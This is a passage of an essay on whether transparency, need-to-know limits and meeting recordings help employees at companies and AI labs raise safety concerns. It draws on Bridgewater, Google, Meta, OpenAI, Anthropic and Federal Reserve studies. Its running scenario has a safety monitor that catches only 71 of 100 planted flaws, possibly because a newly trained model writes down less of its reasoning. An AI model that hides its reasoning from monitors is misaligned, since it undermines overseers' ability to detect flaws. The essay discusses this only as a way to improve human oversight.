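Meanwhile, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces private-sector labour law, had challenged the firm's employment contract. The NLRB's *Complaint and Notice of Hearing* (2016) quotes terms that made any non-public information about the firm's business or people confidential, including who was responsible for what. Without permission, employees couldn't disclose it to newspapers or publish it in books or on blogs. They also promised not to disparage the firm or its staff, and agreed to take claims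 to private arbitration.

The complaint also alleged that Bridgewater indefinitely suspended an employee in January 2016 for threatening to file a charge with the board. Bridgewater denied this. In its answer, the firm said that it had put the employee on fully paid leave for legitimate business reasons, that the contract terms were lawful, and that the employee had accepted them in return for a high six-figure salary plus bonus.

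Bloomberg Law's *Bridgewater Case Ends Without Ruling on Secrecy Agreement* (2016) reports that the NLRB closed the case on 28 October without publicly resolving the charge about secrecy. Outten & Golden's *Bridgewater Settlement Spotlights Employers' Heavy Handed Use of Employment Contract Provisions* (2017), written from the employees' side, calls the outcome a settlement. The contract terms probably didn't come from radical transparency, since Akin Gump's *The NLRB's Complaint Against Bridgewater and What It Means for Investment Managers* (2016) describes them as commonplace at hedge funds and private equity firms. But they show that a company can let its staff see nearly everything while forbidding them to repeat it outside. An employee in that position depends heavily on being able to raise concerns effectively inside the company.

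### What Bridgewater kept and changed

Bar Dea has given some of the strongest evidence that the original system didn't work as Dalio described. In a 2024 interview with the Financial Times, *Bridgewater's chief says he has 'rewired' world's largest hedge fund*, he said that feedback flowed "almost entirely" from the top down when he joined in 2015, and that junior employees now mostly gave it to senior ones. He had an interest in making his reforms look large, but his description is hard to reconcile with the idea that a new graduate could comfortably give the founder a low rating. Perhaps a few junior employees did so conspicuously while most didn't.

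Schatzker (2023) reports in *Ray Dalio is out at Bridgewater* that the culture began to change before Dalio gave up control in 2022. Bridgewater says in *Culture* that it revised several of his principles that year. The newer framework, Bridgewater's account of its "idea meritocracy", keeps the rule that nobody has the right to hold a critical opinion without speaking up. It adds that less powerful people's criticism of the powerful matters most because it faces the most obstacles. Under the framework, leaders must check whether people at all levels are being honest with them, and it counts as a failure if people hold back for fear of backlash. Some things may stay private if managers are open about what they are withholding.

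That is close to an admission that a duty to speak up doesn't remove the fear of doing so. Bertolini described the Dot Collector tool as still in use in 2022, but it is unconfirmed whether Bridgewater kept using it under Bar Dea as sole chief executive.

A 2023 dispute gives a glimpse of the newer culture. An executive who had lost his position in a reorganisation complained internally of favouritism and discrimination, because one of the two people who replaced him was a former girlfriend of Bar Dea's. The board had a law firm investigate, and the investigation found no merit in the claims, according to Burton's sources. Other employees had also worried about how the changes looked, but they told colleagues privately. Bridgewater's co-chairs later said publicly that the complainant was acting "to advance his own self-interest". They were defending an employee they believed he had maligned,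 and they may have been right. Still, anyone else at Bridgewater with an uncertain complaint against a senior person could now see that, if they turned out to be wrong, the co-chairs might publicly question their motives.

### Netflix and GitLab

Other companies have adopted some of these practices. In *Let the sunshine in*, Dean (2022) names the streaming company Netflix as another pioneer of radical transparency. Netflix shares internal information widely, but instead of rating employees continuously, it uses a "keeper test" in which managers consider whether they would fight to keep an employee. If they wouldn't, the employee leaves with generous severance pay.

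Wide access to information didn't by itself produce dissent at Netflix. In 2011 the company announced that it would move its DVD rentals to a separate service called Qwikster, then abandoned the plan within weeks after customers objected. In *No Rules Rules* (2020), co-founder Reed Hastings and Erin Meyer recount that many managers had doubted the plan but hadn't pressed their objections, partly because Hastings had so often been right. The managers evidently had enough information to form doubts, but lacked a reason to think that voicing them would help. Netflix then began asking staff to seek out disagreement before big decisions.

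GitLab, which makes software for developers, documents its work in a public online handbook, and much of its planning is public too. But the handbook tells staff to give negative feedback one to one. Bridgewater might have turned that conversation into a training lesson. A lab could therefore copy GitLab's written records without Bridgewater's public ratings, or share information as Netflix does but make it much harder to dismiss staff.

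### Did the openness cause the candour?

Bridgewater chose its employees carefully. It showed candidates recordings of difficult conversations, and it still assesses every applicant for fit with its culture. A former head of recruitment would reject anyone who had never quit a safe, comfortable job, according to *Bridgewater Associates ex-recruitment boss reveals the secret 'unpopularity' interview test he used* (Royle, 2026). Someone who has already quit a secure job presumably fears losing the next one less, and so might speak up at almost any company.

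Selection continued after hiring. HRM cites a 2016 Reuters report that 25 percent of new employees left within 18 months. Dalio says that people typically need about 18 months to adapt, that most then prefer the system, and that it doesn't suit 25 to 30 percent of the population. If 100 people joined, 25 left within 18 months and 60 of the remaining 75 liked the culture, a survey at that point would find 80 percent support, although only 60 percent of those who joined ended up liking it. Long service is also weak evidence that people liked the culture. More than a quarter of the staff in 2021 had been there for at least ten years, but pay and non-compete clauses also kept people at the firm.

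The opposite bias affects the critics, since former employees and people with legal complaints are more likely than average to have had a bad time. Both groups could be describing their own experiences accurately.

Dalio's power makes the system's effect even harder to isolate. He wrote the principles, and his own card rated him among the most believable people in the company. Ratings from believable people also counted for more, so highly rated people could help keep one another's ratings high. Suppose two junior employees with a weight of 1 each give the founder a 3, and a senior colleague with a weight of 4 gives him a 9. The simple average is 5, but the weighted average is 7. The senior colleague's weight depends partly on the founder's opinion of him. Bridgewater maintained that other believable employees could overrule Dalio, but former employees who had left within a few years told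 Financial Advisor that everyone had to bend to his way.

An older example of successful dissent happened privately, outside the system. In 1993, Dalio (2017) recalls, three senior colleagues he trusted sent him a memo about the harm he was doing to morale and proposed discussing it over dinner. He dates his decision to write down his principles for managing people to this episode.

Investment returns can't settle the question either. Dalio told his TED audience that collective decision-making was the "secret sauce" behind profits in 23 of the previous 26 years. But the flagship fund made only about 3.5 percent a year from the start of 2012 to late 2023, and for most of that period the firm still had Dalio, its meeting recordings and its dot ratings. The fund lost 7.6 percent in 2023, under the revised culture, then gained about 20 percent in the first months of 2024. Interest rates, strategy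 and luck all affect these returns, which don't measure how often employees withheld concerns.

Nobody has compared Bridgewater with a similar fund that lacked its practices, and Kegan and Lahey studied companies that had already succeeded. Bridgewater also introduced its tools together and later changed its leadership, investment process and culture within a few years, so comparing the firm before and after can't isolate the effect of any one change.

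### What carries over to an AI lab

A lab could also hire people who enjoy argument, but it needs to hear from other people too. The person who knows that somebody changed the monitor's setting may be a quiet engineer who would hate working at Bridgewater. If a quarter of a lab's new staff left within 18 months, some would take with them knowledge of its models that few others have, and perhaps concerns they never reported.

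The concentration of power probably carries over, since the executives who want a release on time often influence the careers of the people testing the model. Believability weights could make this worse. Investors build a record as markets confirm or refute their predictions. A researcher who warns of a rare catastrophe may have no record, while a manager who has released ten models without an obvious disaster may seem to have a perfect one.

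A lab can settle some disagreements quickly. It could rerun the test in a week to find out whether the monitor catches only 71 of 100 planted flaws, and it could reasonably give more weight to people who had predicted such results well. It would take much longer to learn whether the drop leads to harm after release.

A lab could also run a comparison that Bridgewater never did, by requiring an issue log in half its teams, chosen at random, and having independent investigators look for problems in all of them. If the log works, the teams using it should report more of the problems that the investigators find, and report them sooner. The sample would be small and the teams would talk to one another, but the result would still be better evidence of cause than Dalio's D-minus or a former intern's story about a bottle.

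## Wide access to information or need-to-know limits

Staff can use an issue log only if they have seen an issue, and need-to-know limits can prevent that. In a well-documented case, Google used such limits to hold off objections to its attempt to build a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly.

### Objections to a secret project

The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) draws on accounts from four people who worked on Dragonfly, including Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer who spoke on the record. Google briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 staff on the project. Executives kept the teams working on it apart and often avoided taking written notes. Some staff heard that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the work with colleagues outside the project. According to one employee, the leadership's "biggest fear was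 that internal opposition would slow our operations".

Zunger did have access, and he objected early. In 2017 he warned executives that Chinese users could face interrogation or detention for what they searched for. He also led the privacy review, one of the checks required for every new Google product, and he and his colleagues wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. He planned to present it to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed. When it finally took place, nobody had told Zunger or the security team. His access let him see the problem, but he couldn't present it to the person who could act on it.

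The limits also made it hard for staff to check what their managers told them. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's Chinese operations, told Dragonfly employees that co-founder Sergey Brin had met Chinese officials and wanted to return to the market. The employees had been told not to discuss the project with Brin. After it became public, Brin said he had known nothing about it, and two of the sources suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented him. Beaumont didn't respond to The Intercept and Google declined to answer its questions, so this is one side's account. But anyone with partial knowledge is in a similar position to those employees. If a manager tells the researcher that another team has already fixed the monitor, and she can't open that team's files, she has to either accept his answer or imply that he is lying.

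The Intercept revealed Dragonfly in August 2018, after Google had kept it secret for more than 18 months. Employees then circulated a letter in which they wrote, "Currently we do not have the information required to make ethically-informed decisions" (The Intercept, 2018).

Google's privacy team learned from the press that Dragonfly engineers had been studying what people typed into 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to work out which websites the new search engine should block. Company rules required the privacy team to review this kind of analysis, but nobody had told them about it. They confronted the executives in charge, and Google cut off the engineers' access to the data. According to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), this stalled work on Dragonfly, and Google moved several groups of engineers to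 other projects.

Once the reviewers knew, they stopped an important part of the project within months. A company rule and a public scandal helped them, and two sources thought the scandal had forced executives to shelve the plan. It's hard to say how much the reviewers would have achieved without the scandal, but they could have objected much earlier if Google had told them what its engineers were doing.

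### When everyone knows

Wide access can also discourage warnings, because an employee may leave it to the many others who have the same information to speak up. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, as when a car breaks down on a busy road and each driver assumes that another will stop. In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) proposed that something similar happens at work and could explain why managers remain unaware of problems that everyone below them knows about.

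Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) summarises three studies. The first was a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company. Employees were less willing to speak up about a problem when they thought their colleagues also knew about it. The survey can't establish why, since a widely known problem may also be an old one that people have given up on. The other two studies were experiments, one with 163 undergraduates and one with 440 working adults, and both had results in the same direction.

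In all three, the effect remained after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. This suggests that reassurance alone may not solve the problem for a lab. The researchers attribute the effect to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person who knows about a problem feels less personally obliged to take on the burden of reporting it.

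Even people who only weigh benefits against downsides can end up in this position. In the original example, the researcher spoke because the expected benefit was 20 points and the expected downside was 15. In a variation, one colleague has the same test result and the same numbers, and a second report adds nothing to the first. If the colleague reports the drop, the researcher gets the benefit without the downside. She therefore does better by keeping quiet whenever she thinks her colleague is more than 25% likely to report, and the colleague reasons the same way about her.

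Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. The researcher was certain to report when she was the only one who knew. When two people know and both follow the same strategy, the only stable one is for each to report with probability 0.25, which leaves a 56 percent chance that neither does. With ten people, the chance that no one reports is about 73 percent, and it approaches 75 percent as the number grows.

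In this model, removing the penalty for reporting and leaving only the 3 points of effort would lower the chance that all ten stay silent from 73 to about 12 percent. The assumption that a second report adds nothing is too pessimistic, because a manager who can dismiss one worried researcher will find it harder to dismiss four. Some people will also report a danger whatever they expect others to do.

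Hussain and colleagues measured how willing each person was to speak up, not whether management eventually heard about the problem. If ten people know about a problem, management may still be more likely to hear about it than if only one person knew, even if each of the ten is half as likely to report it.

A survey of 400 full-time US employees, described by the Institute for Public Relations, found that people who exchanged information with more colleagues, and at more levels of the organisation, were more likely to speak up. This is weak evidence that access to information makes people speak up, because talkative people probably have larger networks and also speak up more. The survey also measured how many people someone talks to, while the bystander studies looked at how many people know the same thing. A researcher could have contacts all over the lab and still be the only one who has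 seen the 71.

### How leaks close things down at Google

Google had an unusually open culture before Dragonfly. At a weekly meeting called TGIF, employees could vote on questions and ask executives directly. Then recordings of contentious sessions began to reach journalists, and Google restricted playback of the meetings. In November 2019, Pichai told staff in an email obtained by The Verge that TGIF would become monthly and focus on products and strategy, with separate town halls for workplace issues. Li (2019), in *Google moving away from weekly ‘TGIF’ company-wide meetings following leaks*, quotes his complaint of a "coordinated effort to share our conversations outside of the company after every TGIF". Pichai also cited a fall in viewership, from 80 percent of staff a decade earlier to 25 percent.

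Access to documents narrowed in the same period. On 25 November 2019, Google fired four engineers for what it called "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies, including opening documents outside the scope of their jobs. Google said the four had systematically accessed and distributed other people's work, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising concerns. The engineers said Google had punished them for organising opposition to its work with US Customs and Border Protection. *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint* (Bergen and Eidelson, 2019) reports both accounts.

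The engineers argued that the documents had been open. One of them, Laurence Berland, said that any employee could have read the files and calendars, according to Fortune (2020). Another, Sophie Waldman, told Vice (*Fired Google Employees Are Filing Labor Complaints With the Government*) that managers kept rewriting the rules so they could decide afterwards that a document had been off limits. In a later complaint, the National Labor Relations Board alleged that Google had applied its "need to know" rules only against employees engaged in legally protected organising, according to Vice. Google maintained that it had acted lawfully.

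Whoever was right, other employees could conclude that having access to a file didn't make it safe to open. A researcher who believed this might not look at another team's test results even if the system let her. If a lab wants staff to use wide access, it has to say in advance what they may read and then keep to it.

Google employees used to write their own questions for TGIF and vote for the ones they wanted leaders to answer. In April 2024 the company switched to an AI-based system for handling the questions, and some employees complained that it gave executives an easy way out, as Fortune (2024) reported. That story, too, relied on anonymous staff who had talked to a news outlet.

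### Meta after Frances Haugen

A leak and the restrictions that followed are more clearly connected at Meta, which was still called Facebook when Frances Haugen left. Haugen, a product manager hired to help protect elections from interference, viewed thousands of internal documents and gave some to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Among other things, the documents showed that the company's own research had linked Instagram to some teenage girls' unhappiness with their bodies.

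In October 2021, Facebook began to limit who could see internal discussion groups on platform safety and election integrity. According to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*, the company argued that leaks made its teams less effective, damaged morale and could put employees working on sensitive subjects at risk. The Independent reports that an engineering director told staff that people often took the leaked material "out of context". This may well have been true, but employees in other parts of the company could no longer read the groups and judge the context for themselves.

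In 2026, a court case brought to light emails in which executives discussed what to do next. The day after the *Journal* published the Instagram findings, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wondered whether the company should change how it studied social issues. He wrote that Apple didn't seem to study such problems, and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". Javier Olivan, a senior colleague, replied that leaks would continue but that trying to understand the issues was still the responsible thing to do.

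Another executive, Guy Rosen, set out options ranging from bringing together the teams studying the most sensitive topics, so that Meta could better control access to their work, to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when necessary. The executives recommended bringing the teams together, according to Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of an article from The Verge. In public, Meta's head of research said that moving about 50 researchers into a central group would help them collaborate, as The Star's *Meta reorganises research department amid scrutiny over findings* (2021) reports. The announcement did not mention controlling access, though both reasons may have been sincere.

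Former employees say that the restrictions eventually reached the research itself. Jason Sattizahn, who studied safety in Meta's virtual reality products, told a US Senate committee that lawyers reviewed sensitive work at every stage after Haugen's disclosures. In his written answers (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025), he says that the lawyers blocked some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, edited the results of nearly all his reports and decided which colleagues could see them. Another former researcher, Savage (2025), says that lawyers prohibited certain topics.

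Meta denies that its lawyers edit results. It says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, and that the changes after Haugen were meant to ensure accurate, high-quality research. The two researchers are clearly hostile to Meta, but Sattizahn's group of six supported its claims with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. The executives' emails show that they wanted more control over access, but not whether lawyers altered findings.

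If the researchers are right, blocking a study is worse for safety dissent than closing a discussion group, because it leaves no one with a finding to raise, rather than just keeping most employees from reading it.

The restrictions also failed to stop the six from taking their evidence to Congress. In 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley asked Meta to answer allegations that it was still retaliating against whistleblowers. Restrictions leave fewer people with something to leak, but those who do have something may see less point in going to their managers first.

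### What the AI labs do

OpenAI has moved towards need-to-know limits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites a July 2025 Financial Times report that the company had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. Employees could access only the projects they were cleared for, a practice called "information tenting". According to The Decoder, OpenAI also introduced biometric checks and kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection.

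The rules also covered conversation. While OpenAI was developing o1, under the code name Strawberry, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that the company later refined the policy but kept the principle. A rule like this removes most of the casual ways someone without clearance might discover a problem, such as overhearing colleagues puzzle over a test result at lunch.

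Anthropic has described a more open arrangement. Every employee has a personal "notebook" channel on Slack, where colleagues can read about that person's current thinking and work. The company's head of growth said he encourages people to "argue with Dario" Amodei, the chief executive, according to Digital Today. Amodei speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks and answers employees' questions on Slack, Fortune (2026) reports. Junior employees can therefore learn a good deal about how he thinks and perhaps how he reacts to disagreement. The head of growth has an incentive to promote the company's culture, however, and open notebooks don't mean that every test result or release decision is open too.

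This openness caused problems for Anthropic in March 2026, during a dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of its models. Amodei called rival OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" in a memo to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Someone leaked the memo to The Information, a technology news site. Amodei apologised for its tone, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reports that the White House had been working on a way to calm the dispute until the leak changed the situation.

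Google and Facebook executives responded to damaging leaks by sharing less with their staff. Anthropic's leaders now have the same incentive, although the company's head of growth was still describing its open notebooks in public a month later. Anthropic's leaders could also keep every channel open but write more cautiously, which would be much harder to detect. Employees would have the same access but learn less from it.

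The evidence from Google concerns the parent company, so it can't show what information a safety researcher at Google DeepMind can access today. The Meta disputes involve social media and virtual reality, and Meta's AI researchers may work under different rules. A lab could also restrict one kind of information while sharing another freely, and a closer look may show that both OpenAI and Anthropic do this.

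### The case for compartmentalisation

A lab has better reasons for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment. Its most valuable asset is a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying to train it and try to remove its safeguards. Research secrets can be even easier to steal, because an employee can memorise a good training method and take it to a rival.

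The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people have access. If each person has a one in a thousand chance per year of giving a secret away, through malice, carelessness or a stolen password, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 86 percent with 2,000 people and about 10 percent with 100. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes each person's risk is independent, but it is hard to dispute that wider access raises the risk.

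Someone who worries about dangerous models has particular reason to take this seriously. If a lab delays a release because of the 71 and a less careful group then steals the model, the delay may achieve nothing. The researcher could, without contradiction, want both more openness about the test and tighter control of the weights.

Compartmentalisation doesn't address every kind of theft, however. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI sped up its security changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Outsiders can collect those outputs by using the product, so keeping employees out of one another's projects would do little to prevent distillation, though it is better suited to stopping spies and disloyal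 staff.

The security argument is also weaker for much of what Google and Meta closed off. Pichai wanted executives to be able to speak candidly, and Facebook wanted to protect its teams and prevent misunderstanding. Those aims are legitimate, but neither a candid answer at a staff meeting nor a finding that a product harms its users is a trade secret on the level of a model's weights. If a lab cites security as its reason for hiding a safety result, employees can reasonably ask how someone who stole the result could misuse it.

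### Separating findings from methods

The information a dissenter needs overlaps only partly with what a thief wants, so a compromise is possible. A lab could set access roughly as follows.

| Information | Use to someone with a safety concern | Main danger if it gets out | Possible access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Small, since she can test the model without copying them | Others run the model without its safeguards | A few people, through controlled systems |
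| Training methods | Explaining why a test result changed | Rivals catch up | The project team and safety staff with clearance |
| Safety test results | Noticing a problem and finding out whether others have seen it | Bad publicity, and hints for evading safeguards | Most staff, without the most exploitable details |
| Release decisions and objections | Learning who decides and whether earlier objections worked | Bad publicity and legal trouble | Most staff |

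Under these rules, the researcher could tell the whole company about the monitor's lower score without saying how the lab trained the new model or which flaws got through. Colleagues on other projects could say whether they had seen something similar, but they probably couldn't tell her why it happened. If the score is lower because a new training method taught the model to write down less of its reasoning, only someone who knows the method is likely to spot the connection.

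Google's Dragonfly project illustrates the argument for giving some safety staff access to every project. Google had a similar safeguard on paper, since its privacy, security and legal teams were supposed to review each new product. But executives could bypass those reviews on Dragonfly by deciding which meetings the reviewers attended and what they were told. A lab adopting the idea would need to give its safety staff a complete list of projects, permission to open files without an invitation, and a way to reach the chief executive that doesn't depend on the project's own managers.

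A central team can also keep information from spreading. Meta's group of about 50 researchers worked across the whole company, and executives liked it partly because it made sensitive findings easier to contain. A lab's cross-project safety team could likewise end up keeping bad results to itself, particularly if its members need permission to share them. The people who ran the test should write the summary that other employees see, because lawyers or the release manager could turn "71 of 100" into "monitoring remains effective in most cases". Anyone who removes a detail for security reasons should have to say so.

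None of this addresses the bystander effect, which gets worse as more people can read the same result. A lab can counter it by making one person responsible for taking each worrying result to whoever decides on the release. That person, who might be the researcher herself, can no longer assume somebody else will do it. The two thousand readers of the internal channel can then check that person's report instead of each wondering whether to make one.

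## Recording meetings and monitoring staff

Colleagues need a record to check whether someone took a worrying result to the person deciding on a release. Bridgewater recorded most of its meetings, partly so that employees could check for themselves what was said. But people who know they are being recorded may not say what they otherwise would.

### Why a record changes what people say

In an unrecorded conversation, the researcher can say that the 71 looks bad, hear that somebody changed a setting, and drop the matter. A month later nobody will remember. If the meeting is recorded, her remark stays on file under her name, and someone deciding on her promotion two years later can listen to it, already knowing how things turned out.

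Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, describe an older theory in which experts who are unsure of their own ability copy one another so that none of them is the only one to make a mistake. By this reasoning, a researcher has an incentive to agree when the rest of the release team calls the drop harmless, because she would share the blame if they were all wrong but bear it alone if she objected and the drop was harmless.

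*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) uses an economic model to show when seeing more of what an expert does makes an employer worse off. In the model, the expert has some private information about the right decision and wants only to seem able. Neither the expert nor the employer knows how able the expert really is. The employer benefits from seeing whether the expert's decision or recommendation turned out to be right. But also seeing the decision or recommendation itself can lead the expert to ignore the private information and do whatever people expect an able expert to do.

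Prat's numerical example fits the researcher's problem if the labels are changed. Suppose a drop in a test score is equally likely to be a false alarm or a real weakness, and half of all researchers are skilled. Skilled researchers always recognise a false alarm, but they are right only half the time when the weakness is real. Unskilled researchers are right half the time in either case. The manager has a recording of what the researcher said, and later learns whether the weakness was real. If researchers always gave their honest opinion, he would reason as follows.

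| What she said | What it turned out to be | Chance that she is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | False alarm | 2/3 |
| False alarm | Real weakness | 1/2 |
| Real weakness | False alarm | 0 |
| Real weakness | Real weakness | 1/2 |

Saying "false alarm" never hurts her reputation more than saying "real weakness", and sometimes it helps a great deal. So she says it every time, even when she believes the weakness is real and has a two in three chance of being right. Everyone else does the same. The manager gets the right answer half the time, which is no better than chance, and he can't learn from the recordings who is skilled.

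Now suppose he sees whether her verdict was right but not what it was. He puts the chance that she is skilled at 3/5 if she was right and 1/3 if she was wrong. She then does best by being right as often as possible, so she says what she thinks and is right five times out of eight.

The result depends on what skilled researchers are good at recognising. If they were the ones who always spotted real weaknesses, the same reasoning would lead everyone to raise the alarm, and the lab would get more warnings than it could handle. If they recognised every false alarm and at least three-quarters of real weaknesses, they could safely be honest on tape. The recording would then do no harm and would help the manager learn whose judgement to trust. Prat also found that experts who know how good they are feel less pressure to conform, although the main results still hold.

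In Prat's example, an investor sees a fund's returns but not its holdings. A manager who knows that a researcher was right probably also knows what she said. A lab could still come close to the investor's position by judging a team on how its forecasts turned out over a year, without replaying recordings of its meetings.

In the model, only the fear of a visible failure deters people from conforming. That deterrent is weak for warnings about rare disasters. A rerun can settle within a week whether the monitor catches only 71 flaws, but it may take years to learn whether the weakness matters, and until then people can safely call the warning a false alarm. Prat concludes that an action shouldn't become visible before its consequences do, and points to Sweden, where citizens have no right to see the papers behind a public decision until officials have implemented it. A lab could similarly open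 the recording of a release meeting after the rerun, but colleagues who might have recognised the problem would then hear about it later.

Fox and Van Weelden argue in *Costly transparency* that even visible consequences can mislead when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the weakness is real, and that releasing a model with the weakness would do ten times as much harm as a needless delay. The lab should delay, because the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 from releasing and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from delaying. But a researcher who wants to be right as often as possible will say "false alarm", and she will look wise 80 percent of the time.

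### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best real-world test of these ideas came about by accident at the US Federal Reserve. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, has up to 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then wiped. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later to publish those of new meetings after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew outsiders would read it.

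The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had opposed publication. He told Congress that members needed to be able to try out half-formed ideas and that he feared the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman, Alan Greenspan, once they knew that transcripts of their meetings would be published. The study examined what members said because votes hide much of their disagreement. Using the transcripts, *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) had shown that members officially dissented in 7.5 percent of votes but disagreed about interest rates in roughly 30 percent of the discussions. An earlier working paper with the same title as the 2008 study (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reported that publication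 changed the incentive to dissent on both current rates and the committee's leaning for the future.

Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) also used Meade's data for a simple count in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*. They covered the 32 meetings before 1993 and the 32 after it, and included only members who had a vote at the time.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced dissents | 48 | 27 |
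| – by governors | 17 | 5 |
| – by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |

The share of opinions that voiced dissent fell from about 15 percent to about 8 percent. Easier decisions probably don't explain the fall, since the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

Swank and his co-authors think that much of the disagreement moved into private talks. In their theory, able experts tend to agree, so a committee that argues in public looks less able, and its members settle their differences beforehand in an unrecorded "pre-meeting". Greenspan had predicted this. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996, recalled that Greenspan used to visit governors individually before the committee met, and later shared his views at a board meeting the day before, where the discussion was "a much truer give-and-take". The regional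 presidents didn't attend, which would explain why their dissent fell by only 29 percent while the governors' fell by 71 percent. But Meyer arrived after the transcripts had come to light, so his memories can't show that publication caused the private talks.

If something similar happened at an AI lab, anyone who counted objections in the recording of a release meeting would find none and wrongly conclude that staff agreed. Junior researchers would lose the most, because nobody has to invite them to the private conversations where colleagues raise objections instead.

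### Less argument and more homework

Hansen and his co-authors studied much more than dissent. They used software to sort the words of the transcripts into topics, and followed the 19 people who were members when the transcripts came to light. They also separated the part of each meeting where members present prepared views of the economy from the part where they respond, mostly without a script, to the chairman's proposal on interest rates.

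In the second part, the average member used 30 percent more words after 1993 and cited 45 percent more numbers, but made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. In other words, members read out longer, more technical speeches and argued less.

Hansen and colleagues don't put much weight on this simple comparison, because the economy changed over those years and Fed staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. So they also compared newcomers with veterans, reasoning that people who have yet to make a reputation have more reason to care about the record. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, newcomers cut their statements in the discussion of interest rates by an extra 34 percent of the pre-1993 average, and their questions by an extra 52 percent. They also became slightly more likely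 to go along with Greenspan.

But newcomers also seem to have prepared better. In the first part of the meeting, their use of numbers rose by an extra 48 percent, and they brought up topics that their colleagues hadn't covered. Hansen and colleagues call this the discipline effect, because people prepare more when they expect an audience. To weigh discipline against conformity, they measured whether other members later talked about the topics a newcomer had raised. By this measure, newcomers gained influence after 1993, including over Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

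That conclusion is less certain than the finding that people changed how they spoke. A newcomer who has learned to guess what the chairman will want to talk about next would also score as influential, and people can influence the topics of discussion without being candid.

The two research teams differ in emphasis partly because they measured different things. Meade and Stasavage compared the whole committee before and after 1993 and looked for disagreement. Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans and also looked for preparation. When they used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent in their own comparison, the effect was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. Their evidence that newcomers in particular dissented less therefore depends on a finer measure, in which software estimates the chance of dissent from the topics a member talks about.

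*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) suggests that decisions can improve even as dissent falls. It covers 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 and 5,570 individual recommendations. Before publication, governors disagreed with the chairman 29 percent of the time. Afterwards the rate fell by about 10 percentage points for governors and by much less for regional presidents. Yet the researchers estimate that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, improving recommendations in recessions but worsening them in booms.

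Iaryczower and colleagues explain this by suggesting that members hid their biases. Somebody who always wants higher rates has a reason to follow the evidence more closely if outsiders can read the transcript. In a lab, a manager who has promised a release date might argue for it less stubbornly if the meeting were recorded. However, nobody knows for certain which interest rate was right at each meeting, so the researchers infer it from a statistical model. Their overall result also gives errors in booms and recessions equal weight, which a lab shouldn't do with needless delays and dangerous releases.

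### From published transcripts to internal recordings

The Fed published its transcripts after a five-year delay, whereas a lab that records its meetings usually shares the recordings only with colleagues. This is in some ways easier on speakers, because colleagues understand the jargon and know that a remark was a guess. They can also use a warning while it still matters. But the researcher's manager could listen to the recording the same afternoon, and he has power over her next project.

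Internal records also sometimes become public. Recordings of Google's staff meetings reached journalists, and a court case exposed what Meta's executives had written to one another. A careful employee will write and speak knowing this could happen.

Committee members also had to give an opinion at every meeting, so conformity showed up in the transcripts as agreement. A researcher can stay quiet, and if she does, a recording won't show whether she had concerns. The fall in questions may be the most relevant result for her. Someone who isn't sure what a number means starts by asking something like "Did anyone change the monitor's settings?", and newcomers at the Fed cut back on questions more than on any other kind of contribution.

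### Workers behind a curtain

Being watched at work can have a similar effect to being recorded in meetings. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, which was in southern China and had 14,000 workers. Managers could see across floors the length of football fields, workers' hats showed their role and rank, and whiteboards at the end of each line displayed output and quality.

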